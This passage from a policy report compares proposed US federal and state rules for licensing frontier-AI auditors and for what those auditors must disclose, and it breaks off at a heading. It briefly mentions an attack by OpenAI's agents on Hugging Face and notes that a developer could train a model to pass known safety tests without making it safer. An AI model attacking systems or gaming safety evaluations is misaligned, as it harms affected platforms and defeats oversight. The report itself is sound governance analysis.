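The licence would have covered more work under the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released in June 2026. *SB 813* (2026), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for a hearing on that bill, summarises the draft. Large frontier developers would have had to retain a licensed IVO twice a year to verify that they complied with the Act and to assess whether their frameworks were adequate. A federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation would have issued the licences, and could have suspended or revoked them or otherwise disciplined the IVOs.

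The July bill put the Under Secretary in charge of licensing, let unlicensed third parties do compliance audits, and kept the licence requirement only for adequacy assessments of the very largest developers. That makes the scheme easier to launch, because a few IVOs could cover the handful of companies involved. For other frontier developers, the bill provides roughly the same protection as Illinois does.

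Neither text is close to becoming law. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* reports that nobody had introduced the June draft, which would also override for three years state laws on the development of AI models. Bills that have not passed when the next Congress begins on January 3, 2027 will lapse, so the FRONTIER Act's sponsor will almost certainly have to introduce it again.

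### California's two half-licences

A licence combines a test of who is fit to do the work with a ban on anyone else doing it. California has enacted both, but in separate laws that do not depend on each other.

SB 813 requires the Government Operations Agency to produce, by January 1, 2028, a procedure for designating independent verification organizations (IVOs) (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026). Applicants will submit their qualifications and the benchmarks and methods they propose to use. The agency must consider whether they can assess the risks of an AI system, whether they employ people with enough technical expertise, and whether they can manage conflicts of interest and stay independent of the companies they assess. IVOs may charge those companies market rates, provided that the fee does not depend on the result.

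The agency must also write procedures for suspending or ending a designation. It has to consider misrepresentation, conflicts of interest, poor records, cybersecurity lapses, failure to follow appropriate standards, and conduct that casts doubt on an IVO's integrity or competence. Approving a model that later fails is not on the list, though a serious enough misjudgment would presumably raise doubts about competence.

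However, no company has to hire an IVO, and other auditors may do the same work. An organisation that lost its designation could keep auditing the same clients. It would lose only the state's assurance that it is competent.

Under AB 1405, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" from January 1, 2029 without registering with the same agency, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). The term means an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems necessary for an AI system to comply with state law. To register, an auditor must pay a fee and supply its contact details, the California laws it audits against, any certifications it holds, and a description of its services in up to 500 words. It must also file a standard operating procedure that refers to any standards the auditor applies and explains the basis for any claims the auditor makes about the accuracy of its methods.

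The agency will publish this information beside a notice that registration is not an endorsement. It will not test applicants, so a firm like those in New York City that ran bias audits on random numbers could easily register.

The law relies instead on rules of conduct. A registered auditor may not check its own work, and its staff may not negotiate for a job with the client during the audit. It may not assign anyone who, as an employee of the client within the past year, had a material role in the subject of the audit. The audit team must collectively have the skills the audit needs. An earlier version also barred auditors from taking a job with the client for a year after the audit, but legislators dropped that rule.

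Anyone can report misconduct, and the agency may then investigate. A violation is grounds for removal from the registry, which would be a serious penalty because the firm could no longer sell covered audits. Before removing an auditor, the agency must give it written notice and a reasonable opportunity to "cure or contest" the removal. That is fair to a firm that forgot to update its paperwork, but it is hard to see how an auditor could cure a conflict of interest it concealed in an audit already delivered.

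A registered auditor with a California accountancy licence satisfies the rules on independence and on the contents of reports by following the accounting profession's own standards. Accounting firms therefore don't have to follow a second set of rules, and the profession's standards cover both independence and competence. If the agency decides that an accountant has broken the law, it notifies the California Board of Accountancy, which investigates and reports back. But an accountancy licence is evidence of skill in accounting, and the big accounting firms that audited Europe's platforms seemed reluctant to assess systemic risk.

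AB 1405 will matter more if California starts requiring audits. Otherwise, it will mainly regulate audits that companies choose to buy. As of July 2026 the state had not required them, although the Assembly committee listed several attempts. Earlier versions of SB 53, the state's 2025 law on frontier AI, and of a law on companion chatbots would have required annual audits, but legislators removed the requirement from both before passing them.

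### What SB 813 lost on the way

The first version of SB 813 to deal with AI, in 2025, was much more ambitious. It would have let the Attorney General designate private organisations, for three years at a time, to certify AI models and applications as acceptably safe. Developers of certified models would have gained some protection in lawsuits.

In a letter that CalMatters reproduces, a coalition of consumer and technology-policy groups opposed that protection and criticised the rules for granting and revoking designations. The coalition read the bill as obliging the Attorney General to designate at least one organisation even if none was good enough. It doubted that any American organisation could meet the requirements, except perhaps Fathom, the bill's sponsor. It also complained that the Attorney General could revoke a designation only if an application was "materially" misleading, if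 the organisation had "systemically" departed from its plan, or if certified models had caused "significant" harm. The FRONTIER Act has kept "materially" in its equivalent rules, but it would not require any harm before an official could revoke a licence, which is a clear improvement.

By June 2026 legislators had dropped the protection from lawsuits and replaced the Attorney General with a seven-member commission. The commission would have written minimum standards for systems that had to comply with state law and advanced standards for systems that went well beyond it. IVOs would have applied the advanced standards.

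Amendments on August 24 removed the commission and both sets of standards. They also clarified that no developer has to hire an IVO or undergo an audit. California therefore has a procedure for recognising expert auditors but no plan to write the standards they would apply.

The opponents of SB 813 changed as the bill changed. In 2025 they included Consumer Attorneys of California and the Children's Advocacy Institute as well as business groups. In July 2026 the Assembly committee listed only business groups as opponents. TechNet, a technology trade association, and the Valley Industry and Commerce Association opposed the bill, and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed it unless it was amended. Supporters included Fathom, the Omidyar Network, the Alliance for Secure AI and the Little Hoover Commission. The California Initiative for Technology & Democracy, which had opposed the 2025 version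 of SB 813, backed AB 1405. The Chamber, TechNet and two other trade groups opposed AB 1405.

### Licences before standards

Business groups mainly object that a state cannot sensibly recognise auditors before anyone has agreed how to do an audit. The Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade group whose members include OpenAI, Microsoft and the accounting firm EY, made this case most fully in a letter sent the day after the August amendments. It argued that California has not decided which uses of AI need outside audits or what those audits should evaluate, and that methods still vary with the system and the risk. An agency that designates auditors now, it said, will end up favouring some methods before anyone knows which are best, and the agency's approval will carry weight with customers and courts.

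The letter also points to real gaps in SB 813. The bill doesn't require applicants to have a minimum level of experience, a record of similar work, accreditation under a recognised scheme or independent evidence that their methods are valid. The Alliance would prefer California to build on the work of international bodies such as ISO and its partner the IEC, whose joint AI committee has published more than 20 standards. TechNet added that Ohio and Connecticut were working on their own schemes, so developers could face several incompatible sets of best practices.

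In their letter against AB 1405, the Chamber and its allies called AI auditing "virtually non-existent" as an industry. They wanted auditors to have professional credentials, follow clear standards and face legal consequences for misconduct. The Assembly committee took this as an argument for legislation. It concluded that audit requirements kept failing in California because the state had no way to determine who may audit, what standards they must apply and how to hold them accountable. If nobody requires audits until there is a recognised profession with standards, auditors will have little work from which to develop those standards.

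Supporters also see an advantage in letting auditors choose their methods. Andrew Freedman, Fathom's chief executive, says in ISE Magazine's *California Legislature Passes AI Safety Bill Establishing Independent Verification Framework* that independent verification keeps pace with technology "instead of freezing a single test into law". In its 2025 analysis of AB 1405, which CalMatters reproduces, the committee argued that practices would improve as audits became more common. It noted that New York City's hiring law had already helped create a group of AI auditing firms.

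New York City's experience counts against that argument, because demand for audits there did not even produce an agreed way to calculate an impact ratio. The city could have settled the calculation with a clearer rule, without waiting for a mature profession.

Waiting for international standards also has a problem, because they may contain as little technical detail as ISO/IEC 42001 does. An auditor could follow that standard and still have no view on the example developer's threshold.

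The objection is much stronger against some rules than others. Regulators already know enough to forbid auditors from checking their own work or taking a fee that depends on the result, and to make them keep records and describe what they could not examine. AB 1405 does most of this without settling any technical question. But there is no agreed rule for how much help with a biological weapon is too much, and SB 813 has an agency certify expertise in assessing this sort of risk. The Business Software Alliance is probably right that California cannot yet certify this expertise well, but that is a weak reason to oppose a registry with rules of conduct.

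The business groups' position on standards is also awkward. The Chamber complained that AI audits had no standards, then objected to the commission that would have developed them. Its reason was that seven people could not master health care, finance, transport and every other field that uses AI, whereas standards bodies can draw on thousands of specialists. The Business Software Alliance welcomed the commission's removal and, in the same letter, criticised SB 813 for still being vague. Most of its members would be subject to any audits, and at least one sells auditing services.

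The FRONTIER Act takes a middle course. Each applicant would propose its own methods, the Under Secretary and the expert panels would judge them, and the approved plans would serve as the first working standards. That could work with a few applicants and a well-staffed office. It could also produce several standards, some stricter than others, and developers would be free to hire the IVO with the least strict one.

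### New York's delayed licence

The New York bill would require every large frontier developer to engage a verifier each year to check whether it had complied with its own framework. Until the end of 2028, the developer could choose any verifier, as long as neither had a financial stake in the other. From January 1, 2029, it could use only a verifier accredited by the responsible state office. What the bill calls accreditation would in effect be a licence, since developers could not hire an unaccredited verifier.

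To be accredited, a verifier would need expertise in corporate compliance and the safety of frontier models, and the ability to deal with conflicts of interest. The office would set the remaining terms by July 1, 2028, including the grounds for revocation and how much access developers must give. It could also bar a verifier's employees from working for a frontier developer for a time afterwards. It would review its rules every year to take account of gaps in past audits, new science and changes in the market.

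This order is a reasonable answer to the business groups. If the bill passed soon, officials would have seen a round or two of real audits before they had to define a good one. California's agency will have much less evidence, because nobody there has to commission an audit. However, the first reports would come from firms that no official had vetted. By 2029 those firms would have experience and established clients, and the office might find it awkward to refuse them licences.

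The verifier's questions would also be narrow. It could say where a framework needed "additional clarity and detail", but only to make compliance easier to assess. The example developer's threshold is clear, so it would pass.

Assembly Member Wright requested the bill, which went to the Committee on Science and Technology on July 29. New York's two-year legislative session ends with 2026, so the bill will probably have to be reintroduced in January. Illinois developers' first audits are due in 2028, a year before either New York's accreditation rule or California's registry would restrict who could perform such audits.

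### Evaluators chosen by the state

On December 7, 2026, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the California legislator behind AB 1405, introduced a bill that would take the choice of evaluator away from the company. According to her office's summary, *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), the state would assign evaluators to work inside any developer that spends more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development. Developers would have to assess their models for catastrophic risk before using them internally or releasing them, and the state's Office of Emergency Services could issue emergency orders.

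In *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*, Washenko (2026) reports that the Assure Act would also cover more companies than California's existing law. In *RTFB*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the Act's threshold at 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the figure in the Illinois law.

Bauer-Kahan's office presents the bill partly as a response to an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The office says SB 53 left it unclear whether developers had to report such incidents, so most of what the public knows came from companies that chose to disclose it.

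The bill has unusually powerful support for a new bill. Attorney General Rob Bonta and the advocacy groups Encode and Secure AI Project are co-sponsors, and the Speaker of the Assembly is a co-author. The AI commentator Mowshowitz strongly endorses the bill but expects fixes to its technical problems. Mowshowitz quotes approving remarks from individual employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, though these do not commit their employers. Mowshowitz also expects critics to call the bill regulatory capture, arguing that rules for frontier companies end up favouring them, but disagrees because the bill's main burdens would fall on those companies alone.

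At least one company's leader has asked for something similar. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for legislation that would put evaluators inside frontier labs. Anthropic's position had been changing steadily, and the Assembly committee traced part of that change. In 2024 the company favoured outside testing but thought it too early to know what standards to apply. In June 2026 Amodei wanted the government to be able to block models that failed tests by a qualified third party, and Anthropic proposed "exploring a licensing system to qualify evaluators". Anthropic would be among the companies examined, so its support suggests that it considers the burden bearable, but is weaker evidence that the evaluators would be strict.

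If the state assigns the evaluators, a developer cannot shop for a lenient one or drop one that criticises it. Neither a registry nor a licence prevents either practice. But officials who assign evaluators must still judge who is competent, which requires the same knowledge as licensing them. California's criteria for recognising expert AI auditors are not due until January 2028. If the Assure Act passes in 2027 and takes effect quickly, the state may have to send evaluators into the most advanced AI companies before it has decided what qualifications evaluators need.

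## What a licensed auditor must disclose, to whom and how fast

A licensing office can check an auditor's staff and methods before granting a licence. Once the auditor starts work inside a company, the office knows only what someone tells it, so its oversight depends heavily on what the auditor must report, to whom and how quickly.

The FRONTIER Act contains the most detailed disclosure duties. Obernolte introduced it as H.R. 9925 on July 23, 2026, with five original cosponsors, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Congress has been slow to act on AI safety, and Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month. MLex (2026) expects California's new laws to preview what other states will do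 next year, but their disclosure duties are much weaker than the FRONTIER Act's.

### What each duty is for

Some duties require the auditor to disclose facts about itself, such as who funds it and which of its staff used to work for the client. These duties are meant to counter capture by the client. If an official knows that an auditor earns 70% of its income from the example developer, they can read its clean reports more sceptically or order a second assessment. Disclosure doesn't end the auditor's dependence on its client, so it helps only if the official acts on it.

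Requiring auditors to describe their methods and limits helps expose underpowered audits. Two auditors may both report that the example developer kept to its biological-weapons rule. If one had to disclose that it tested the model with the safeguards switched off, and the other that it read the company's own summary, readers would give the first report more weight.

An auditor may also have to disclose problems it finds with the client. Otherwise, even an excellent auditor could find a problem that only it and the client know about. In New York City, some auditors had clients who paid for a bias audit and then declined to post it.

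Who receives a disclosure matters as much as what it covers. The client can fix a problem fastest, but it can also suppress the report. A regulator can demand changes and compare one auditor's work with another's, if its staff have time to read the reports. The public has no such powers, but researchers, customers and rival auditors may notice what a busy or captured regulator has missed. These readers don't all need the same facts. The exact wording that gets a request past a biological-weapons filter should go only to the developer and the regulator, but there is little reason to hide an auditor's sources of income from anyone.

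| Measure | What the auditor discloses about itself | What the regulator gets about the client | What the public gets about the client |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, licensed assessment | Funding, revenue and conflicts of interest, under rules to come | The full report, at the same time as the developer | A summary and redacted report from the developer within 30 days |
| FRONTIER Act, unlicensed compliance audit | Staff and conflicts, in the report | A redacted copy within 30 days; the bill is unclear about the full one | The same |
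| Illinois SB 315 | Staff and conflicts, in the report | A redacted copy within 30 days | The same |
| California SB 813 | An annual report on methods and changes in funding | Nothing | Nothing |
| California AB 1405 | Registration details, which the state publishes | Nothing routinely | Nothing |
| New York A. 11636 | Under rules to come | The full report, if it asks | A summary from the auditor within 60 days |

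### A report delivered on March 1

Under the bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, a licensed IVO would report on each very large developer at least every six months, and more often if it judged that the risks called for it. The report would cover the IVO's methods, the materials it read, any material limit on its access, the failures it identified and the fixes it recommended. A senior officer of the IVO would certify that the report was accurate and omitted nothing material, and that the IVO was qualified and free of conflicts of interest.

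Suppose an IVO concludes that the example developer's biological-weapons threshold is too high to catch a dangerous model. It recommends a lower threshold and new tests in a report delivered on March 1. If everyone uses all the time the bill allows, the schedule is as follows.

| Date | Document | Sender and recipient |
|---|---|---|
| March 1 | Assessment report | IVO to the Under Secretary and the developer simultaneously |
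| March 15 | Reply describing the fixes made or planned | Developer to the IVO |
| March 22 | Signed opinion on whether those fixes are adequate | IVO to the developer |
| March 31 | Follow-up report, including the IVO's opinion | Developer to the Under Secretary |
| March 31 | Summary and redacted assessment report | Developer to the public, the Under Secretary, the U.S. Attorney General and any state attorneys general who have opted in |
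| September 1 | Next assessment report | IVO to the Under Secretary and the developer simultaneously |

The simultaneous delivery on March 1 removes the opportunity developers have in Illinois to seek changes to a report before the state sees it. There, the auditor gives its report to the developer, which has 30 days to pass it on. A developer that dislikes the sentence "the threshold cannot detect the danger" can ask for "the threshold would benefit from further review" instead. An auditor that wants next year's contract may agree, and the state would see only the revised report.

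Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary would already have the auditor's original wording by the time the developer read it. The developer could dispute the finding only in its reply, which officials could compare with the original. The rule would also protect the auditor if a client pressed for changes, because the auditor could truthfully say it was too late to make them.

However, the bill doesn't mention drafts. An auditor has good reasons to show its client a draft, such as to check that it tested the right version of the model, so the negotiation could move to February. The IVO would have to keep the materials supporting its report for five years and show them to the Under Secretary or the Attorney General on request, and these might include drafts. A rule requiring the IVO to keep every draft and log the changes its client asked for would remove the doubt.

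The opinion of March 22 has less protection. Suppose the example developer replies that it will "review" its threshold by the end of the year. The IVO must then judge whether that reply is adequate, and its opinion determines whether officials regard the problem as solved. The IVO sends this opinion only to the developer, which must pass it on within nine days. The developer could not lawfully omit the opinion from its follow-up report, but it could use those nine days to ask the IVO for a more favorable one. Sending the opinion to both recipients at once would take almost no extra effort.

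The public might never see the IVO's opinion of the developer's reply. The bill makes the developer publish the assessment report, but not the reply or the opinion. Readers would learn that the threshold was too high, but would have to wait for the next report, perhaps until the end of September, to find out whether the developer had lowered it.

### Warnings between reports

Between regular reports, an IVO would have to send a supplemental report within seven days if it determined that a favourable finding no longer held or that its recommended fixes would no longer be enough. It would have to do the same if something the developer had told the Under Secretary in a follow-up report became inaccurate or misleading. The IVO would again send the report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time.

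Suppose the IVO concludes on April 10 that a new feature letting customers retrain the model has invalidated its March findings. Its supplemental report is due by April 17. If it arrives that day, the developer has until April 24 to reply, the IVO has until May 1 to give its opinion, and the developer must send its response and the opinion to the Under Secretary by May 8. State attorneys general who had opted in would receive supplemental reports, but the developer would not have to publish them.

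The deadline is shorter for an emergency. An IVO that determines that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce as soon as practicable and within 72 hours. In the example, the deadline would be April 13. The Secretary could then order the developer to suspend or restrict the model. The IVO could also refer lesser violations, such as a refusal to give it access, to the Attorney General, but it would not have to.

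Both deadlines start when the IVO makes its own determination, so an auditor that doesn't want to upset its client can keep investigating for weeks without starting either deadline. The bill has a better rule for developers, who must report a critical safety incident, such as the theft of a model's weights, within 72 hours of learning facts sufficient for a reasonable belief that it has happened. A developer therefore can't gain time by declining to reach a conclusion, and the same wording would work for IVOs.

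Illinois also gives developers 72 hours to report critical safety incidents, and 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to a summary by Carahsoft, which sells technology to governments.

### Who decides what to black out

The developer would prepare the public version of an IVO's report. It could redact only what was reasonably necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, personal privacy or its "risk-prevention mechanisms", and would have to describe and justify what it removed.

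The last of these grounds could cover most of the report, because an IVO's main job is to assess how a developer prevents risks. A cautious lawyer might well black out the sentence "the filter missed 30 of 100 test requests" because it describes a risk-prevention mechanism, even though publishing it would not tell anyone how to get past the filter. The Illinois Act's grounds are narrower. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, which describes the text before the governor signed it, lists trade secrets, cybersecurity, and public and national security.

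The U.S. Attorney General, or a state attorney general who had opted in, could challenge a redaction as too broad. The Under Secretary would then have 30 days to rule, and could read the full report in private. The Under Secretary could also begin a review without a request. The IVO could not formally challenge a redaction, although it is the only outside party that knows from the start what the developer removed.

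Journalists and researchers could not start a dispute either. They also could not obtain the report under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public access to federal records, because the bill exempts the assessment reports, summaries and supporting materials that the Under Secretary receives under the licensing scheme. Some exemption is necessary because a competitor could otherwise request the full report the day after it arrived. But the exemption leaves the public dependent on the developer's version and on officials willing to challenge it.

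In Illinois, according to Latham & Watkins, the developer sends a redacted copy of the audit report to the state's emergency management agency and Attorney General. It keeps the full report for as long as it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterwards. The officials may therefore lack the evidence they need to judge the quality of the audit.

The FRONTIER Act contradicts itself on compliance audits, which do not require a licensed auditor. One provision gives the Under Secretary access only to a redacted report, even on request. Another requires the developer to send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy of anything it has redacted for publication. The second makes more sense, because a regulator needs the full report to tell whether the developer redacted it honestly.

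### What California and New York ask for

California's two laws require some disclosure about auditors but almost none about the companies they examine. The final text of SB 813, as reproduced by the bill-tracking site GovBuddy (2026), requires a designated IVO to report once a year to the Government Operations Agency and the state legislature, beginning no sooner than 12 months after its designation. The IVO must summarise its standards and methods, update its application, and describe any changes to its governance or funding that bear on its independence. It may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details if it explains why, but it must keep the redacted information for five years.

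This could help officials notice capture, but only slowly. An IVO that was designated in January 2028 and accepted a large donation from a developer in February might not have to report it until 2029. SB 813 also doesn't require an IVO to report anything about a client, even if it discovers that the client's model gave usable help with a biological weapon.

AB 1405 requires a registered auditor to correct its public registration details within 90 days of a material change. The auditor may redact trade secrets from the operating procedure it files. After an audit, the auditor gives its report to the auditee, and the law doesn't require either of them to send the report to the state. The report must list any matters within its scope that the auditor did not assess, and any material gaps in the evidence or access it had. These disclosures would show that an audit was too limited, but only the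 auditee, which may have caused the gaps, is guaranteed to see them. The auditor must keep its reports and the supporting evidence for at least 10 years, and the agency can obtain information if someone complains about the auditor.

Earlier versions of AB 1405 barred auditors from disclosing confidential information except in certain circumstances. Legislators removed that ban from the final text, which CalMatters reproduces. This probably changes little in practice, because a client can put the same ban in its contract. An earlier draft in Emerging Technology Observatory's *California AB 1405 (AI auditors)* also expressly forbade knowing, material misrepresentations in audit reports. The final text omits that prohibition too, though a false report would presumably still violate the duty to exercise objective judgment.

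AB 1405 overrides contracts that would silence an auditor's own employees. Employees who have reasonable cause to believe that the auditor is breaking the law may report it to the Attorney General, the Labor Commissioner or the agency's misconduct website, and the auditor may not retaliate. This would protect a junior auditor whose manager deleted a finding to please the client, but not one whose firm had followed every rule and whose only concern was that the client's model was dangerous.

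The New York State Assembly bill, A. 11636, would have the auditor publish its own summary, so the developer would not control how the public first heard about the findings. If the auditor completed its report on March 1, its summary would be due by April 30, and the developer would then have 15 days to link to it. State officials could inspect the full report only if they asked for it, and the bill would exempt it from public-records requests.

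The verifier would also have to check whether the developer had properly redacted its framework and other published safety documents. It would look for contradictions between its findings and what the developer had told the public or the government about catastrophic risk. If the example developer's chief executive told legislators that the company had never skipped a biological-weapons test, and the verifier found that it had skipped two, the verifier would have to report the contradiction. None of the other measures gives auditors this task. The task is sensible because the auditor is often the only outsider who can tell that such a statement is false.

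### Auditors who publish their own reviews

Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework*, a set of policy proposals issued in June 2026, would give auditors more freedom to publish. Developers would publish a risk report at least every six months, and an independent evaluator would read the unredacted version and publish a review of it. The review would assess the report's information and reasoning, consider whether the redactions were appropriate and how much they mattered, and state any disagreement with the developer's main conclusions. The evaluator would have to protect confidential information, such as a model's architecture or size, but could otherwise generally publish what it liked, including complaints about the developer's conduct during the review.

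The proposal also sets a good standard for redactions. Someone who reads only the public report should be able to follow most of the reasoning and reach a similar conclusion about the level of risk as someone with access to everything. The example developer could withhold the questions in its biological-weapons test and still meet this standard, but it could not withhold the fact that no plausible model could cross its threshold. An evaluator who has read both versions is well placed to apply the standard.

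To qualify, evaluators would have to certify their independence, which might include disclosing their funding, shareholdings and board positions. Anthropic's proposal sets no deadline for the review and does not explain who would settle a dispute over what counts as confidential. Notably, Anthropic accepts public criticism in principle, even though it would be among the companies under review. But a developer that could define "confidential" broadly would have less to fear from that criticism.

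*AI Gatekeepers* (Langenbucher, 2026) proposes that auditors publicly disclose their testing standards and methods in general terms. Each company would receive a certificate or score that shows the result and explains what the auditor tested, without revealing how the company met the requirements. Publishing the methods would let developers prepare for the tests early, and let regulators and competing auditors learn from each other while the methods are still developing.

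Langenbucher notes that the detailed documentation and transparency rules in the EU's AI Act apply to AI providers and reach the auditors who support them only indirectly. The paper also cites a survey by Costanza-Chock and colleagues, in which the auditors that respondents named as the best in the field tended to be those that publish their methods and results.

An auditor's methods may be trade secrets, and Langenbucher accepts that compulsory disclosure would make auditors' services more interchangeable and could lock in standards too early. The paper argues that disclosure is worth these drawbacks because the alternative is opaque certificates from auditors whose failures nobody can observe. Reputation gives such auditors little reason to be careful.

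The scheme would have worked well for New York City's bias audits, because an auditor that had to describe its methods would have found it hard to sell tests based on random scores. The scheme is less suited to frontier AI. A developer that knew the details of a biological-weapons test could train its model to do well on the test without making the model safer, so auditors would have to keep some of their methods secret. Langenbucher also warns that people are likely to read an AI certificate as approval of the whole product, and a short score would encourage that mistake. For the few largest developers, a published review like the one Anthropic proposes would be much more informative.

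### The case against wide disclosure

According to the trade-secrets argument, a thorough auditor must see information that competitors would pay for, and a report that explains its conclusions will reveal some of it to them. Developers will therefore show auditors less, and audits will get worse.

The first step is clearly right, but the next two depend on who receives the report. If a regulator keeps the full version confidential, competitors learn nothing from it. Courts already separate useful explanations from trade secrets. In *Dun & Bradstreet*, a 2025 case cited by Langenbucher, the EU's highest court ruled that people's right to an explanation of an automated decision entitles them to enough information to understand and contest it, though the company may be able to withhold the algorithm itself.

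The last step assumes that developers can choose what to show. Under the FRONTIER Act, a very large developer that denied a licensed IVO timely access could face a penalty of up to $1 million a day. The IVO would also have to describe in its report any material limit on its access. A developer could still cooperate slowly and grudgingly, which is much harder to penalise.

Confidentiality rules can also weaken the audit. In the FRONTIER Act's compliance audits, a developer could make the auditor work on site and could restrict note-taking and copying. This would reduce leaks but leave the auditor with less evidence to show anyone who later questioned its conclusion.

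Security is a better reason for secrecy, since a leak could harm people who have nothing to do with the company. A public report that explained how to get past a biological-weapons filter would help attackers until the developer repaired it. The FRONTIER Act's 30-day publication deadline applies even if the filter hasn't been repaired, so developers need to be able to redact such details. Many of these redactions are no longer needed after the repair, but neither the FRONTIER Act nor the New York bill requires anyone to restore the missing text. Redactions that conceal an unrepaired fault could expire once the developer repairs it.

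Government files are a risk too. The Under Secretary would hold full accounts of the weaknesses in every very large developer's safeguards, which foreign intelligence services would want to read. The bill requires a secure way to submit reports, but it is unclear whether state attorneys general who opted in would receive full or redacted copies, and each extra full copy would add to the risk.

Another objection is that disclosure makes staff less candid. An engineer might mention in an interview that the team raised the biological-weapons threshold after seeing the new model's score. An engineer who knows that the remark could reach a regulator within days may not make it, especially with a company lawyer in the room.

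Some protections exist. The FRONTIER Act would let developers remove personal information from public reports. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), Illinois requires large frontier developers to run an anonymous internal reporting process, send monthly updates to the employee who raised the concern, and give officers and directors quarterly summaries. Employees there can also use the state Attorney General's hotline. Some employees may speak more freely if they believe that someone with the power to act will read the result.

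These protections mainly help people who have already decided to complain. They do much less for someone who makes a casual remark in an interview, which may be how an auditor first learns where to look. The FRONTIER Act makes the problem worse by giving the Attorney General, who would also sue developers for penalties, access on request to an IVO's supporting materials, which could include interview notes. It would be better to leave such notes with the auditor unless officials had reason to doubt the audit. The first audits in Illinois are not due until 2028, so the size of this effect is still a guess.

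The last objection is that disclosure duties encourage box-ticking. A law can only require items that it can describe, and officials will find it easier to check that each item is present than to judge its quality. Auditors will then put their effort into completing the list. In Illinois, the report must cover the auditor's methods and conflicts of interest and carry the lead auditor's signature, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. It must also explain each deviation from the Act, as Skadden notes. An auditor that did little checking would have no deviations to explain and could complete the rest of the report quickly.

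A duty to describe limits can also produce boilerplate. An auditor could truthfully write "we did not test every version of the model" in every report without telling readers anything useful. A better rule would require the auditor to list what it asked for, what the company refused and which conclusions were weaker as a result. Officials could compare these lists across auditors and years. If there were five very large developers, IVOs would produce about ten regular reports a year, so even a small office could read them closely enough to notice copied text.

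### Losing a licence or paying a fine

Under the FRONTIER Act, developers could be fined for failing to disclose, but IVOs could not. Each day of delay would count as a separate violation, so a very large developer that published its report 20 days late could owe up to $20 million. The Under Secretary would have to revoke an IVO's licence on finding that it had failed to meet its obligations, including its reporting deadlines and a ban on knowing, material misrepresentations and omissions.

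Suppose the example developer refuses to show its IVO the release log, and will drop the IVO if it reports the refusal. Reporting it would cost the IVO the $3 million it charges each client a year. If officials had a 20% chance of discovering that the IVO stayed silent, and the penalty were a $1 million fine, silence would cost it $200,000 on average, so it would do better to keep quiet.

Losing the licence would cost the IVO all its clients. With ten clients, it would lose $30 million a year. A 20% chance of discovery makes the expected loss $6 million, so it would do better to report. With four clients, the expected loss is only $2.4 million, and it would do better to stay silent. On these assumptions, the threat of losing the licence deters silence only if the chance of discovery multiplied by the number of clients is greater than one. An IVO with a single client would always gain by staying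 silent. There are only a handful of very large developers, so few IVOs will ever have ten clients of that size. Reputation and conscience will lead some auditors to report anyway.

The chance of discovery therefore matters a great deal. Officials will easily notice a missing report because they know when it is due, but they may never learn of a refusal that both the IVO and the developer conceal. It would help to require each of them to send the regulator its own list of the IVO's requests and the developer's answers, since any difference between the lists would show that someone was hiding something. If the two agreed to hide the refusal, officials would have to rely on an employee to report it.

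The FRONTIER Act's penalty for IVOs is also too blunt. Read literally, it means an IVO would lose its licence for sending one supplemental report a day late. An official with only two IVOs to choose from would be very reluctant to enforce that, and might ignore small breaches. Modest fines for lateness, with revocation for concealment, would be easier to enforce consistently.

The states' penalties for auditors have different gaps. New York's proposed fines, like those in Illinois, would fall on developers. A New York verifier that failed to publish its summary could lose its accreditation, but only if the state office included that penalty in rules it has not yet written. In California, an auditor that broke AB 1405's disclosure rules could lose its registration, whereas an IVO that misled the state under SB 813 would lose only its optional designation. Illinois does not license auditors,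 so one that conceals a refusal may face little penalty under the Act itself.

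## How reporting duties have worked in finance and food safety

Under the FRONTIER Act, an auditor's deadline for warning the government would begin when the auditor concluded that something was wrong. Auditors of American listed companies have worked under a similar rule since 1996, and auditors in the European Union and the United Kingdom have related duties. Food safety auditors in one American programme must warn the regulator as soon as they find a serious health risk. These older laws provide some evidence on whether auditors report their clients and whether the threat of a report makes audits worse.

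### Section 10A, step by step

Congress added Section 10A to the Securities Exchange Act in 1995. It covers auditors of companies that file accounts with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American stock market regulator. Suppose an auditor finds that a listed software company has backdated a large contract, so that revenue from February appears in the previous year's accounts. GAO's *Securities Exchange Act* (2003), a review by the agency that audits federal programmes for Congress, describes what should happen next:

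1. The auditor tells the appropriate level of management as soon as possible, and makes sure that the board or its audit committee knows.
2. The auditor considers whether the illegal act has a material effect on the accounts, whether senior management has failed to put it right in good time, and whether that failure is likely to make the auditor resign or depart from its standard report.
3. If the answer to all three is yes, the auditor reports its conclusions directly to the board.
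4. The board informs the SEC within one business day and sends the auditor a copy of the notice.
5. If the copy does not arrive in time, the auditor sends its own report to the SEC within one more business day.

If the auditor reports to the board on a Monday, the SEC should hear from the board by Tuesday or from the auditor by Wednesday. An auditor that resigns still has to report. The SEC keeps the reports confidential, and the Act protects auditors from private lawsuits over their contents.

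The deadlines are strict once the board has the report, but the auditor has no fixed deadline for reporting to the board. The U.S. Code (2019) requires it to do so "as soon as practicable" after reaching its conclusions, and an auditor could spend months discussing a backdated contract with managers before reaching any. The company can also end the process by correcting its accounts. This is usually good for investors, but the SEC may never learn about the backdating.

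### Twenty-nine reports in seven years

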